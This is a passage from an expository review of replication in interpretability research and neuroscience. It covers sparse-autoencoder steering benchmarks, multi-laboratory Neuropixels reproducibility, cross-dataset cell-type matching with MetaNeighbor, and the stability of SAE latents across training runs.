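Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a 0 on any of them makes the whole score 0, so an answer that only repeats "bridge" scores 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering |
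|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on detection. LoRA adjusts a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a direction for both tasks at once from labelled examples. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. This takes almost no computation but did better than the SAE. Prompting asks the model to mention the concept.

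Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts and nearly the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE latent that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. A direction that carries information about a concept can therefore be a poor way to make the model talk about it.

The effects of steering also depend on its strength. Wu and colleagues set the strength by multiplying each latent's maximum activation by a chosen factor. Higher factors always made the model follow instructions less well. In the earlier layers, the concept rating rose and then fell as the factor increased.

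### Choosing better latents to steer

Arad and colleagues explain some of the SAEs' poor results by distinguishing input features from output features. An input feature responds to a pattern in the text, and an output feature makes the model produce certain words. For each latent, they list the 20 tokens that its direction most favours when they apply the model's final output step to it. A latent has a high input score if the tokens that activate it are also on this list. To get the output score, they push the latent strongly on a neutral prompt and measure the increase in

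$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens the model knows.

Across the layers of two Gemma models, few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input features, which respond to patterns in the model's input, were common in early layers, and output features, which have an interpretable effect on the model's output, were common in late ones. Steering with a latent for the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". Steering with a latent for "hair", which had an input score of zero, made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

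When Arad and colleagues removed latents with low output scores, the rest steered better. Removing the same number at random, a proper control for the selection, made no significant difference. However, they measured success by how often the model produced tokens from the same list that defines the output score, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. On AxBench, a more independent test, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Filtering alone therefore multiplied their scores by 1.9 and 1.2. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Filtering also removed the concepts that belonged to the rejected latents, whereas the rival methods' scores cover all the concepts.

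Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had put on posts in 11 online forums, on subjects such as cooking and physics. They matched latents to these tags and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum. In several forums the latents steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Simple tags such as "baseball" are easier targets than many automatic labels, and prompting also did better with them. The experiment covers only an SAE's best-matched latents, not the many thousands of others.

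Statistical ranking is not a dependable way to find latents that steer well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with more of the top-ranked latents did not consistently improve the result, and that some partly random sets did better than the top-ranked set. With enough random sets, a few will do better by chance, so the first finding is more reliable. Jedryszek and Crook found that a latent's automated interpretability score hardly predicted whether steering would succeed. The correlation was 0.06 in their ordinary SAE and 0.14 in the one with the weight penalty.

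### Why steering cannot settle whether a feature is real

A latent may steer badly even if it matches a real feature perfectly. The model may use the feature only to interpret its input, as with the latent for "primary", so steering with it may not make the model write about that concept. A latent that tracks open brackets could be essential for correct code and still score zero in AxBench, where success means an essay on the subject. The label may also be wrong, so that the judge looks for the wrong change. Finally, the steering may be too weak or too strong, or later layers may counteract it.

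Successful steering does not prove that the model uses the steered direction either. A push along one direction also moves the activations along similar ones, so a large enough push may produce the expected behaviour even if the model does not use that exact direction. Difference in means steers better than the average SAE latent, though its direction is the gap between two average activations and may combine several features. Prompting, which identifies no direction, steers best of all.

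Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering can confirm a latent's true label, because steering is a causal experiment and does not depend on the quirks of one dataset. They are right about the latent's effect on the output. If steering along its direction reliably produces text about baseball, the direction does promote baseball. But the label may still be wrong about when the latent is active, as the AxBench results suggest. The evidence is much stronger when the latent is active on the right text, a modest change within its natural range has the predicted effect, and similar latents do not have that effect.

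### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often show what changed when they intervened and treat that as an explanation of why the change identifies a particular mechanism. They want interpretability papers to adopt a practice from economics. Anyone who makes a causal claim should say so, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

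Lin and Liu list four assumptions for SAEs: the dictionary matches the directions the model uses, its features do not break down into simpler ones, each latent stands for a single concept, and the dictionary includes every feature that matters to the behaviour. They examined ten prominent papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but the two people who coded those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have known whether the main text had such a section. The coders also agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging how fully each disclosed its assumptions. As Lin and Liu say, the case for disclosure does not depend on these counts.

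Not every claim needs all four assumptions. "Adding this direction makes the model refuse more often" requires only a fair comparison with other directions. "The model uses a refusal feature, and this latent is it" also requires the dictionary to match the model's own directions. "The model cannot refuse without this latent" requires a complete dictionary and accounting for self-repair. Completeness is the easiest of the four to doubt. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary, which had about 34 million latents.

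## Replication of recordings and cell types across laboratories

Neuroscientists who have tested a result in their own animals also need to know whether another laboratory would get it. Nobody can record the same neuron in two mice, so neuroscientists compare distributions, such as firing rates in one brain area, or categories, such as the cell types that two groups find in the same tissue.

### Ten laboratories and one recording site

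Most neuroscience data come from small laboratories with their own equipment and habits. Banga and colleagues, who wrote the RIGOR criteria for single units, belong to the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration. Ten of its laboratories ran the same experiment with procedures as similar as they could make them. If results differ even under those conditions, they will probably differ more between laboratories that don't standardize their procedures.

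The team calls a result reproducible if it varies no more across laboratories than within them, so that someone analysing the data could not tell which laboratory an observation came from. If firing rates in some area vary twofold between mice in every laboratory, a twofold difference between a mouse in London and one in New York is consistent with reproducibility. The drawback is that a very noisy measurement easily meets this definition.

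Each laboratory trained mice to move a striped pattern to the centre of a screen by turning a small wheel. The experimenters then lowered a Neuropixels probe 4 millimetres into the brain at the same planned coordinates and angle. On this path, the probe should pass through a visual area of the cortex, two parts of the hippocampus (CA1 and the dentate gyrus) and two nuclei of the thalamus (LP and PO).

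The laboratories made 121 recordings and analysed 82, which contained 5,312 neurons that passed the single-unit criteria. Of the 39 excluded recordings, 18 were incomplete because equipment had failed or the brain could not be examined afterwards. Another 16 failed checks of overall recording quality, ten of them because of noisy channels, and in the other five the mouse completed fewer than 400 trials. Many of the excluded recordings were obvious outliers, so the findings apply to data from which a laboratory has already removed about a third of the recordings.

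### Where the probes went

Experimenters often had to shift the probe slightly to avoid a blood vessel, and these shifts averaged 104 micrometres. But images of the brains showed that the probes had entered 356 micrometres from the planned point on average, and their angle was off by 7.5 degrees. Over a depth of 4 millimetres, that angle moves the tip sideways by about half a millimetre, and several probes missed LP or PO.

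Neither the animal's weight nor its brain size predicted the error at the surface. Banga and colleagues suspect this error comes from the skull landmarks that surgeons measure from, which may not sit over exactly the same part of the brain in every mouse. The error in angle was mostly a consistent tilt between the surgical coordinates and the standard brain atlas, so other laboratories can correct for it.

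No laboratory placed its probes detectably less accurately than the others, so placement was reproducible by the study's definition, although it was poor in all of them. A neuroscientist who relied on the planned coordinates would assign some neurons to the wrong area, and two groups could then disagree about an area that one of them had not recorded from. Depth estimates can also be wrong. A reviewer of the study by Banga and colleagues pointed out that estimates based only on the probe's dye track sometimes differed by up to a millimetre. The team had corrected them using electrical landmarks, such as the strong slow signals of the dentate gyrus.

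### Differences between laboratories

To compare laboratories, the team took a measurement such as firing rate and found the largest gap between its cumulative distribution in one laboratory and that in the other nine. They repeated this for every laboratory and kept the gap for the one that differed most. Then they randomly reassigned the mice to laboratories 50,000 times and counted how often the resulting gap was at least as large. They shuffled mice rather than individual neurons because neurons from the same mouse are not independent observations.

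A significant result here meant a failure to reproduce, so the usual strict correction for multiple tests would have hidden failures. The team therefore set the threshold at 0.01 and did not correct for the number of measurements. They also calculated how far one laboratory's values would have to shift before the test became significant, which was usually less than one standard deviation of that laboratory's values. The test is still fairly blunt, since a laboratory whose neurons differed from everyone else's by half a standard deviation might pass.

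The team tested five basic properties of the recordings, including firing rate and the number of good neurons per channel, in each of the five brain areas. Only spike size in the visual area differed between laboratories. A classifier given all five properties together could predict a recording's brain area but not its laboratory. When the team used the same software to re-sort recordings from two other large projects, the yield of good neurons depended on the brain region but not detectably on who had made the recording.

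The neurons' activity during the task was less consistent. The team applied six common tests of whether a neuron changes its firing with the stimulus, the movement or the reward. The share of neurons that passed differed between laboratories only for the stimulus in the visual area. The size of the changes differed for some tests in the thalamus. Outlying laboratories caused these differences. In PO, for example, one laboratory found no average change in firing when the mouse moved, while another found a large and consistent one. In the visual area, all four mice from one laboratory had an unusually high share of responsive neurons. The team found no explanation in the animals' behaviour or the neurons' positions.

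Small samples made some real differences hard to see. In LP, 697 of 1,337 neurons changed their firing as movement began, and 292 fired differently for left and right movements. Banga and colleagues report that the difference between these two kinds of response is clear in the combined data but much less clear in any single laboratory's data.

The team also summarized the time course of each neuron's activity in two numbers. With all areas pooled, neurons from seven of the ten laboratories differed significantly from the rest. Within single areas, only 6 of 40 combinations of laboratory and area differed significantly, though chance would produce fewer than one. Pooling probably exaggerates the disagreement, because laboratories whose probes strayed in different directions sampled the areas in different proportions. The test also counted each neuron as a separate observation, so one unusual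 mouse could make its laboratory look different.

A reviewer objected that testing one variable at a time overstates the problem. A mouse that sees a pattern on the left usually also chooses left and moves its paws to do so, so most researchers now fit a regression model that includes all of these variables. The team added such a model and described each of 1,767 neurons by 32 coefficients. A classifier identified the brain area from these coefficients with an $F_1$ of 0.35, far better than chance. When the task was to identify the laboratory, the $F_1$ was 0.14, and about a third of random shufflings scored at least as high.

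Banga and colleagues conclude that results are more robust when researchers consider a neuron's full response. This is somewhat reassuring, but 0.35 is a low score for telling apart areas as different as the hippocampus and the thalamus, and a method that barely separates those could easily miss a modest difference between laboratories. Better support comes from another model in the study, which predicted each neuron's firing from about 20 variables. Information about which laboratory made the recording hardly improved its predictions.

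Data from all ten laboratories went through the same analysis. One centre imaged the brains, and the same automatic software sorted all the spikes. When a reviewer asked for a comparison with sorting by hand, the team replied that this would need a separate paper, and that hand-sorted data would have raised doubts about whether the results were independently reproducible. The study therefore shows that ten laboratories can collect nearly equivalent data, but it does not test whether they would have drawn the same conclusions if each had used its own sorter and criteria.

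### Matching cell types with MetaNeighbor

Two research groups that cluster gene-expression data rarely use the same names or find the same number of clusters. *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data* (Crow, Paul and colleagues, 2018) introduced MetaNeighbor, a method that measures how well clusters from one dataset reappear in another. It starts from the clusters each group has already published.

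The researcher first picks genes whose activity varies strongly between cells and uses them to compute the similarity of every pair of cells, including pairs from different datasets. She then hides the cell-type labels of one dataset and scores each of its cells for a given type, such as chandelier cells. The score is the share of the cell's total similarity that comes from labelled chandelier cells in the other datasets. Dividing by the total keeps a cell from scoring high just because it resembles every type. For example, a cell with a total similarity of 100, of which 30 comes from chandelier cells, scores 0.3, while a cell with 40 out of 200 scores 0.2.

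Finally the researcher ranks the hidden cells by score, reveals their labels, and checks whether the true chandelier cells came out on top. The result is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the ranking score that Heap and colleagues used for labels. Here it is the probability that a cell of the type outranks a cell of another type:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\sum_i \text{rank}_i}{N\,N_{\text{neg}}} - \frac{N+1}{2\,N_{\text{neg}}}$$

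$N$ is the number of cells of the type, $N_{\text{neg}}$ is the number of other cells, and the sum is over the ranks of the $N$ cells, with the highest score ranked highest. Suppose there are five hidden cells and the two chandelier cells have ranks 5 and 3. The AUROC is $8/6 - 3/6$, or 0.83, because the chandelier cells score higher in five of the six possible comparisons with other cells. Guessing gives 0.5. The researcher then hides the labels of another dataset instead, repeats the procedure, and averages the results. Because she ranks each cell only against others from its own dataset, a technical difference that affects a whole dataset equally has little effect on the result.

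Crow and colleagues tested the method on artificial cell types, which they made by replacing most of the gene values in excitatory neurons with values from inhibitory ones. The score hardly depended on how rare the type was. When the artificial type differed from inhibitory neurons in only about a tenth of its genes, the average score was still 0.71.

Across eight datasets, even randomly chosen sets of genes could make the broad distinction between neurons and other cells, with an average score of 0.80. A high score for a particular set of genes is therefore not evidence that those genes define the cell type.

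The harder test used inhibitory interneurons from three studies, which had divided them into 45 subtypes. Crow and colleagues counted two subtypes as replicates if each was the other's best match or if they scored at least 0.95. By this rule, 24 of the 45 had evidence of replication, and they formed 11 groups. One study had genetically selected its cells from populations whose shape and electrical behaviour researchers already knew, and all six of its subtypes had matches. The other 39 subtypes came from clustering, and 18 of them had matches.

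The other 21 clustered subtypes may still be real. One study may have split a type that another left whole. For example, nearly all the subtypes marked by the gene *Pvalb* in one dataset scored above 0.9 against a single broad type in another. Crow and colleagues warn that their estimates are optimistic, because most of the clusters were defined by gene expression in the first place. A type's score also depends on which cells it is compared with, so they recommend comparing each type with its closest relatives.

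### Two atlases of the mouse brain

In 2023 two groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain. One sequenced about 4 million whole cells and sorted them into 5,322 clusters, and the other sequenced 4.4 million cell nuclei and found 5,030. The two atlases could still divide the cells differently, so the similar totals are not enough to establish that the mouse brain has about 5,000 cell types.

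French, Suresh and Gillis (2025), in *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*, used MetaNeighbor to compare clusters between the two atlases. When they ranked a cluster's counterpart against all other cells, almost every cluster scored above 0.95. They then measured how well the method could distinguish between the two clusters in the other atlas that most resembled a given cluster. The average score fell to 0.60 for clusters from the whole-cell atlas and 0.63 for clusters from the nucleus atlas. Even these scores may be too high, because the method calls whichever cluster scores higher the best match, which tends to push the result above 0.5.

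Both scores can be right because nearly all the cells in a brain are unlike any given cluster. Suppose a cluster of 100 neurons has ten close relatives of 100 cells each, and the method cannot distinguish it from them at all. If the atlas has 4 million cells and the method separates the cluster perfectly from the rest, the only errors come from half of the comparisons with those 1,000 relatives. The AUROC is then

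$$1 - \frac{0.5 \times 1{,}000}{4{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9999$$

A score near 1 against the whole brain therefore shows that the cluster belongs to the right family, but gives almost no information about whether it is distinct within that family.

The short lists of marker genes that accompany the atlases, typically four genes per cluster, have the same weakness. The markers distinguished their own cluster from all other cells with average scores above 0.92. But when French and colleagues used each set of markers to rank every cluster in its own atlas, the intended cluster ranked first only about 6% of the time.

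They found 2,009 reciprocal matches, pairs in which each cluster was the other's best match. That is 38% of the clusters in one atlas and 40% in the other. The count looks impressive, but it is weak evidence by itself. French and colleagues used a single score for each pair of clusters, the same in both directions. A pair is a reciprocal match if its score beats all the others that involve either cluster. If the scores were pure noise, each of the $5{,}322 \times 5{,}030$ pairs would have a 1 in 10,351 chance of this, so the expected number of matches would be

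$$\frac{5{,}322 \times 5{,}030}{5{,}322 + 5{,}030 - 1} \approx 2{,}586$$

However, matched clusters lie close together in the brain, whereas noise would match clusters from anywhere in it. In a separate dataset that recorded where each cell was, the centres of matched clusters were 0.43 millimetres apart on average, compared with 0.95 millimetres for the next most similar clusters. French and colleagues had not used location to find the matches, so their closeness is much stronger evidence than the number of matches. Stricter thresholds left 612 high-confidence matches.

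Matched clusters contain 76% of the nuclei and 50% of the whole cells, which are larger than their shares of the clusters. The ten largest clusters contain 52% of all nuclei and 29% of all whole cells, so a few matches among them can cover more cells than hundreds of matches among small clusters. One match, for example, joins the granule cells of the cerebellum, which are extremely numerous. In the whole-cell atlas, however, the typical matched cluster was smaller than the typical unmatched one. The share of cells is the more useful measure for judging whether most cells have a reliable label, while the share of clusters is more useful to someone planning a long study of one rare cluster.

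Replication also varied by region. It was high in the cerebellum, which has few cell types, and low in the hypothalamus, which has many. Part of this difference may come from how finely the atlases divide each region. French and colleagues note that granule cells express relatively few genes, so clustering algorithms have little basis for splitting them. They also suspect that many of the smallest clusters come from splitting real types too finely.

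### Finer categories replicate less well

In an earlier study of a single brain region, *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) clustered seven gene-expression datasets separately and found 70 clusters that replicated in at least two of them. Their threshold was an AUROC of 0.7, well below the 0.95 that Crow and colleagues used. Each cluster could also be matched in any of six other datasets, whereas a cluster in either whole-brain atlas had only one other dataset to match against. The 70 types are well supported, but because of these differences their number is not directly comparable with the 2,009 matches.

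When Yao and colleagues pooled the datasets and varied how finely they divided the cells, replication fell as the number of clusters rose. Suresh, Crow and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of primate brains highlights human-specific regulatory evolution*, found the same pattern across humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets:

| Cells compared | Level of detail | Replication |
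|---|---|---|
| Mouse motor cortex | Fewer than 50 clusters | Median score above 0.8 |
| Mouse motor cortex | 50 to 120 clusters | Median score around 0.7 |
| Cortex of five primates | 24 subclasses | Nearly perfect |
| Cortex of five primates | 103 to 151 clusters per species | Many overlap; 57 groups shared by all five |

Yao and colleagues also tested how many clusters a single dataset could support. They clustered the cells using half of the genes, then checked how well a cell's cluster predicted the expression of the other half in held-out cells. Too few clusters give crude predictions, and too many fit noise. The largest datasets supported up to about 600 clusters. When they clustered several datasets jointly and tested the result in one of them, the limit was about 100.

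A cluster can pass the test within one dataset and still not be a distinct type. If a researcher groups adults by height into one-centimetre bands, the bands will predict arm length in people she has not measured, but nobody would call them types of person. Yao and colleagues think that some of their finest clusters are similarly arbitrary divisions of a continuous range. They concluded that the data support anywhere from about 30 to 116 types in the motor cortex.

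Fine clusters can also replicate poorly because sequencing misses many of a cell's molecules, so two distinct but similar types may overlap in the data. Better measurements would separate those types, but they would not create a boundary where cells vary continuously. A low score between neighbouring clusters does not show which explanation is right.

The Allen Institute's *New Consensus Whole Mouse Brain Taxonomy Available for Download and Programmatic Access* describes a single classification built from both whole-brain atlases. It has 414 subclasses and 6,721 clusters, more clusters than either atlas. The classification gives researchers a common set of names and may well be better than either original. But because it was built from both datasets, researchers will need new data to check whether its clusters replicate.

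### The missing Pax6 interneurons

Subclasses replicate so well that researchers noticed when one seemed to be missing. Atlases of the primate cortex include a subclass of interneurons named after the gene *PAX6*, but atlases of the mouse brain do not. Either primates had evolved a new kind of interneuron, or mice had it too and researchers had classified it under other names.

In *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass*, Werner, Suresh and colleagues (2026) concluded that mouse Pax6 interneurons had been classified under other subclasses. They used MetaNeighbor to find the primate subclass most similar to each cluster that replicated across eight mouse datasets. They compared each cluster's best primate match with its second best, which avoids the inflated scores that come from comparing a cluster with the whole brain. The clusters that clearly matched the primate Pax6 subclass included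 nearly all those that mouse researchers had labelled Sncg and some labelled Lamp5 and Vip.

The old labels came from single marker genes, which have different patterns of activity in mice and primates. *Sncg* is a strong marker of the Sncg subclass in mice, but in primates it is more active in interneurons that originate in a different part of the embryonic brain. *Pax6* would also have been misleading, because in mice most of its activity is in the cells labelled Lamp5, which are only part of the matching group. Profiles based on many genes were more reliable, and even sets of ten primate markers usually matched the expected mouse subclass.

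The mouse atlases had grouped cells correctly at the finest level. Both the clusters and the name Sncg replicated across mouse datasets. Comparing more mice would only have confirmed the name, because every mouse atlas followed the same naming convention. Only a comparison with other species could show that "Sncg" referred to different cells in mice and primates.

The primate subclass called Sncg now appears to be evolutionarily new. Werner and colleagues found it again in two more primate datasets, but its closest counterpart in mice, rats and tree shrews was only a weak match, an unusual group of Vip cells. They suggest that the primate cells evolved from a similar group, and say that confirming this will require data from more distant species.

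They argue that replication across datasets and, where possible, across species should be the first test of a cell type defined by gene expression, because a pattern that has survived tens of millions of years of separate evolution is unlikely to be an accident of clustering. This argument is good for the broad subclasses they studied but applies less easily to fine clusters, since a continuous range of cells could also survive in several species, and an algorithm might divide it at similar places each time. They also left out clusters that some of the primate species lacked and mouse clusters that fell between two primate subclasses, which makes their matches look cleaner than the full data would. Some of those intermediate cells may be real types missing from the primate classification.

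## Replication of model features across runs, methods, models and teams

Interpretability researchers can copy a language model's weights exactly, so every team that uses a copy gets the same activations for the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. If two SAEs trained on one model return different latents, the cause must lie in the SAEs, their training data or their settings. Neuroscientists cannot copy a mouse's brain for another laboratory, so their results can also differ because the laboratories studied different animals.

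Researchers can repeat a search for features at four levels:

| What changes | Counterpart in neuroscience | What agreement makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The seed | Rerunning a spike sorter on the same recording | An accident of one training run |
| The training text or the SAE's design | Another analysis of the same animal | A quirk of one dataset or algorithm |
| The language model | Another animal | A peculiarity of one model |
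| The team, with its own code and criteria | Another laboratory | One group's errors and habits |

Most of the evidence concerns new seeds, which are the cheapest to test.

### Deciding whether two latents match

Two SAEs could learn identical directions and list them in different orders, so a researcher first has to work out which latents correspond. If both SAEs read the same layer of the same model, she can compare their directions by cosine similarity. Suppose SAEs A and B have three latents each, with these invented similarities:

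| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Matching each latent in A to its nearest neighbour in B pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. A one-to-one assignment, like the one in SynthSAEBench's direction score, instead maximizes the total similarity, and the Hungarian algorithm can find it efficiently. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 2.15.

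The assignment gives every latent a partner, even a poor one, so the researcher also sets a similarity threshold for counting a pair as a match. At 0.7, the usual choice, two of the three pairs match, so the dictionaries share 67% of their latents. At 0.8 they share 33%, and at 0.4 they share 100%. Their mean similarity of 0.72 needs no threshold, but it doesn't show that A3 has no good counterpart.

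A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance in a space of several hundred dimensions, but it is a loose standard for calling two directions the same. Two directions that just meet it are about 45 degrees apart, and only about half of the squared length of one lies along the other.

### A new seed on the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched latents one-to-one between runs, once by decoder direction and once by encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two runs shared 30% of their latents for TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Using nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one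 matching hardly changed the share.

Adding more runs increased the share of matched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The latents that fired least often were the most likely to lack a counterpart.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and an unrelated description. Failing to find a property in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

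Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. Their TopK SAEs reached a consistency score of 0.80, also on Pythia-160M. Like the 0.72 in the example, this score is the mean similarity of matched decoder directions, not a share of latents. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and half had 0.65, the mean would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

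The two studies differed in other ways too. Song and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used dictionaries half the size, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Song and colleagues also tried many settings for each SAE design and reported those with the highest consistency across three runs. A researcher can therefore achieve a score of 0.80 after tuning for consistency, but should not expect it from an arbitrary SAE.

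Agreement was again higher for latents that fired more often. Pairs that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times per million. Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated how alike the two descriptions in each pair were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

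Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely. Otherwise, they argue, others cannot reproduce findings about particular latents, and labelling has to start again after every training run. They accept that a single run may be enough for exploration, but not for claims about causes or safety. The request is reasonable because a second training run is usually affordable, at least for small models. However, an average over the dictionary does not show whether a particular latent will reappear.

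### How often each latent reappears

To answer that question, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They took one SAE as the reference and counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to each of its latents:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for latent } i}{95}$$

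The average was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Agreement was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the rule was looser, since it ignores encoder weights.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed a random set of stable latents from the reconstruction, then separately removed four times as many unstable ones. Stable latents fired about 2.4 times as often, so the larger number of unstable latents more than made up for their lower frequency. Even so, removing the unstable latents had much less effect on both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. As a group, unstable latents evidently contribute little, though a rare latent could still matter a great deal for the few texts on which it fires.

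Unstable latents responded to superficial patterns in text more often than stable ones did. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. As training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

They also ran a null control on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated label scores could still be high. This supports Heap and colleagues' warning about label scores and shows that reappearance can distinguish a trained model from a random one where those scores may not.

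### Why a plane can replicate when its axes do not

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same part of the activation space. Suppose some activations lie in a plane. One SAE learns the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another learns $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, which are the same axes turned by 45 degrees. Both SAEs can reconstruct the point $(1, 2)$, the first with activities of 1 and 2 and the second with activities of about 2.12 and 0.71.

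No direction in one SAE has a similarity above 0.71 with any in the other, so a threshold of 0.75 would give no matches at all. Yet both pairs span the same plane, and the matrix that projects a vector onto it is the same for both:

$$P = d_1 d_1^\top + d_2 d_2^\top$$

The mismatch can be worse in more dimensions. In a four-dimensional subspace, two complete sets of perpendicular axes can have no similarity above 0.5.

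Sparsity can determine which axes are right. If most points lie along $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, because two properties rarely occur together, the first SAE needs only one active latent for most of them. The second cannot reconstruct $(2, 0)$ without another latent, because it would need a negative activity. Training would then favour the first SAE's axes. If the points are spread evenly in every direction, no pair of axes is better than another, and the seed can determine which pair an SAE learns.

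Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. They placed 80 in general positions and 20 in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The researchers trained a classifier to recognize unstable latents in GPT-2 from their directions in one SAE. It did nearly as well on other SAEs, with an $F_1$ of around 0.7, even though only about a tenth of latents are unstable. The region containing unstable latents therefore replicates, but it is much larger than a plane. Its effective number of dimensions was 59 to 65% of the model's total, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The researchers say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises in this way.

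### When the answer is unique

A set of features is identifiable if the data allow only one answer, apart from the order and scale of the directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, explain how sparsity can make this possible even when there are more features than dimensions. The dictionary must not give the same activation vector two sparse descriptions. For a dictionary matrix $A$ and any two lists of activities $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries each, this means

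$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

Song and colleagues call this the spark condition. The theorem they use also requires perfect reconstruction, at most $k$ active latents for every vector, and sufficiently varied data. For $m$ latents, it guarantees a unique answer from a suitable set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples. With 16,384 latents and 32 active at a time, that is about $10^{200}$ examples. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In a toy experiment with 16 features and 3 active, the formula gives about 940,000 examples, but TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97 from 50,000. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

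Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a broader result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a well-behaved dictionary, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs with enough variation in strength. Under these assumptions, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer features per input, and a smaller well-behaved dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones if training comes close to the best possible loss, the number of active latents is right, and no two features almost always occur together.

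These assumptions are strong for language, where some combinations of features are impossible. For instance, "golden retriever" never occurs without "dog". Peng and colleagues extend the recovery result to simple hierarchies, where an SAE can identify when each feature is active, although the feature's exact direction is not unique.

### New data and new designs

If these theorems describe real models, SAEs trained on different text should agree on the features common to both. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on a large text collection and four subsets of it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched from one SAE to another, and more common features were more likely to match. At most 15% of directions from principal component analysis matched. Some comparisons used overlapping text, which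 probably raised the agreement. A forum study, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, found that changing the dataset altered the set of latents more than changing the seed did.

The amount of data also matters, even when reconstruction gives no sign of it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK design on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was only slightly worse at 5 million tokens and very close to the reference at 25 million. Matches to the reference's latents rose much more:

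| Training tokens | Strict matches | Same partner by encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 66.6% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 80.2% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 83.5% |

Strict matches follow Paulo and Belrose's rule. The other measure omits the similarity threshold and requires only that the encoder and decoder assignments give a feature the same partner. Ghosh and colleagues interpret its high values as evidence that recognizable counterparts appear early.

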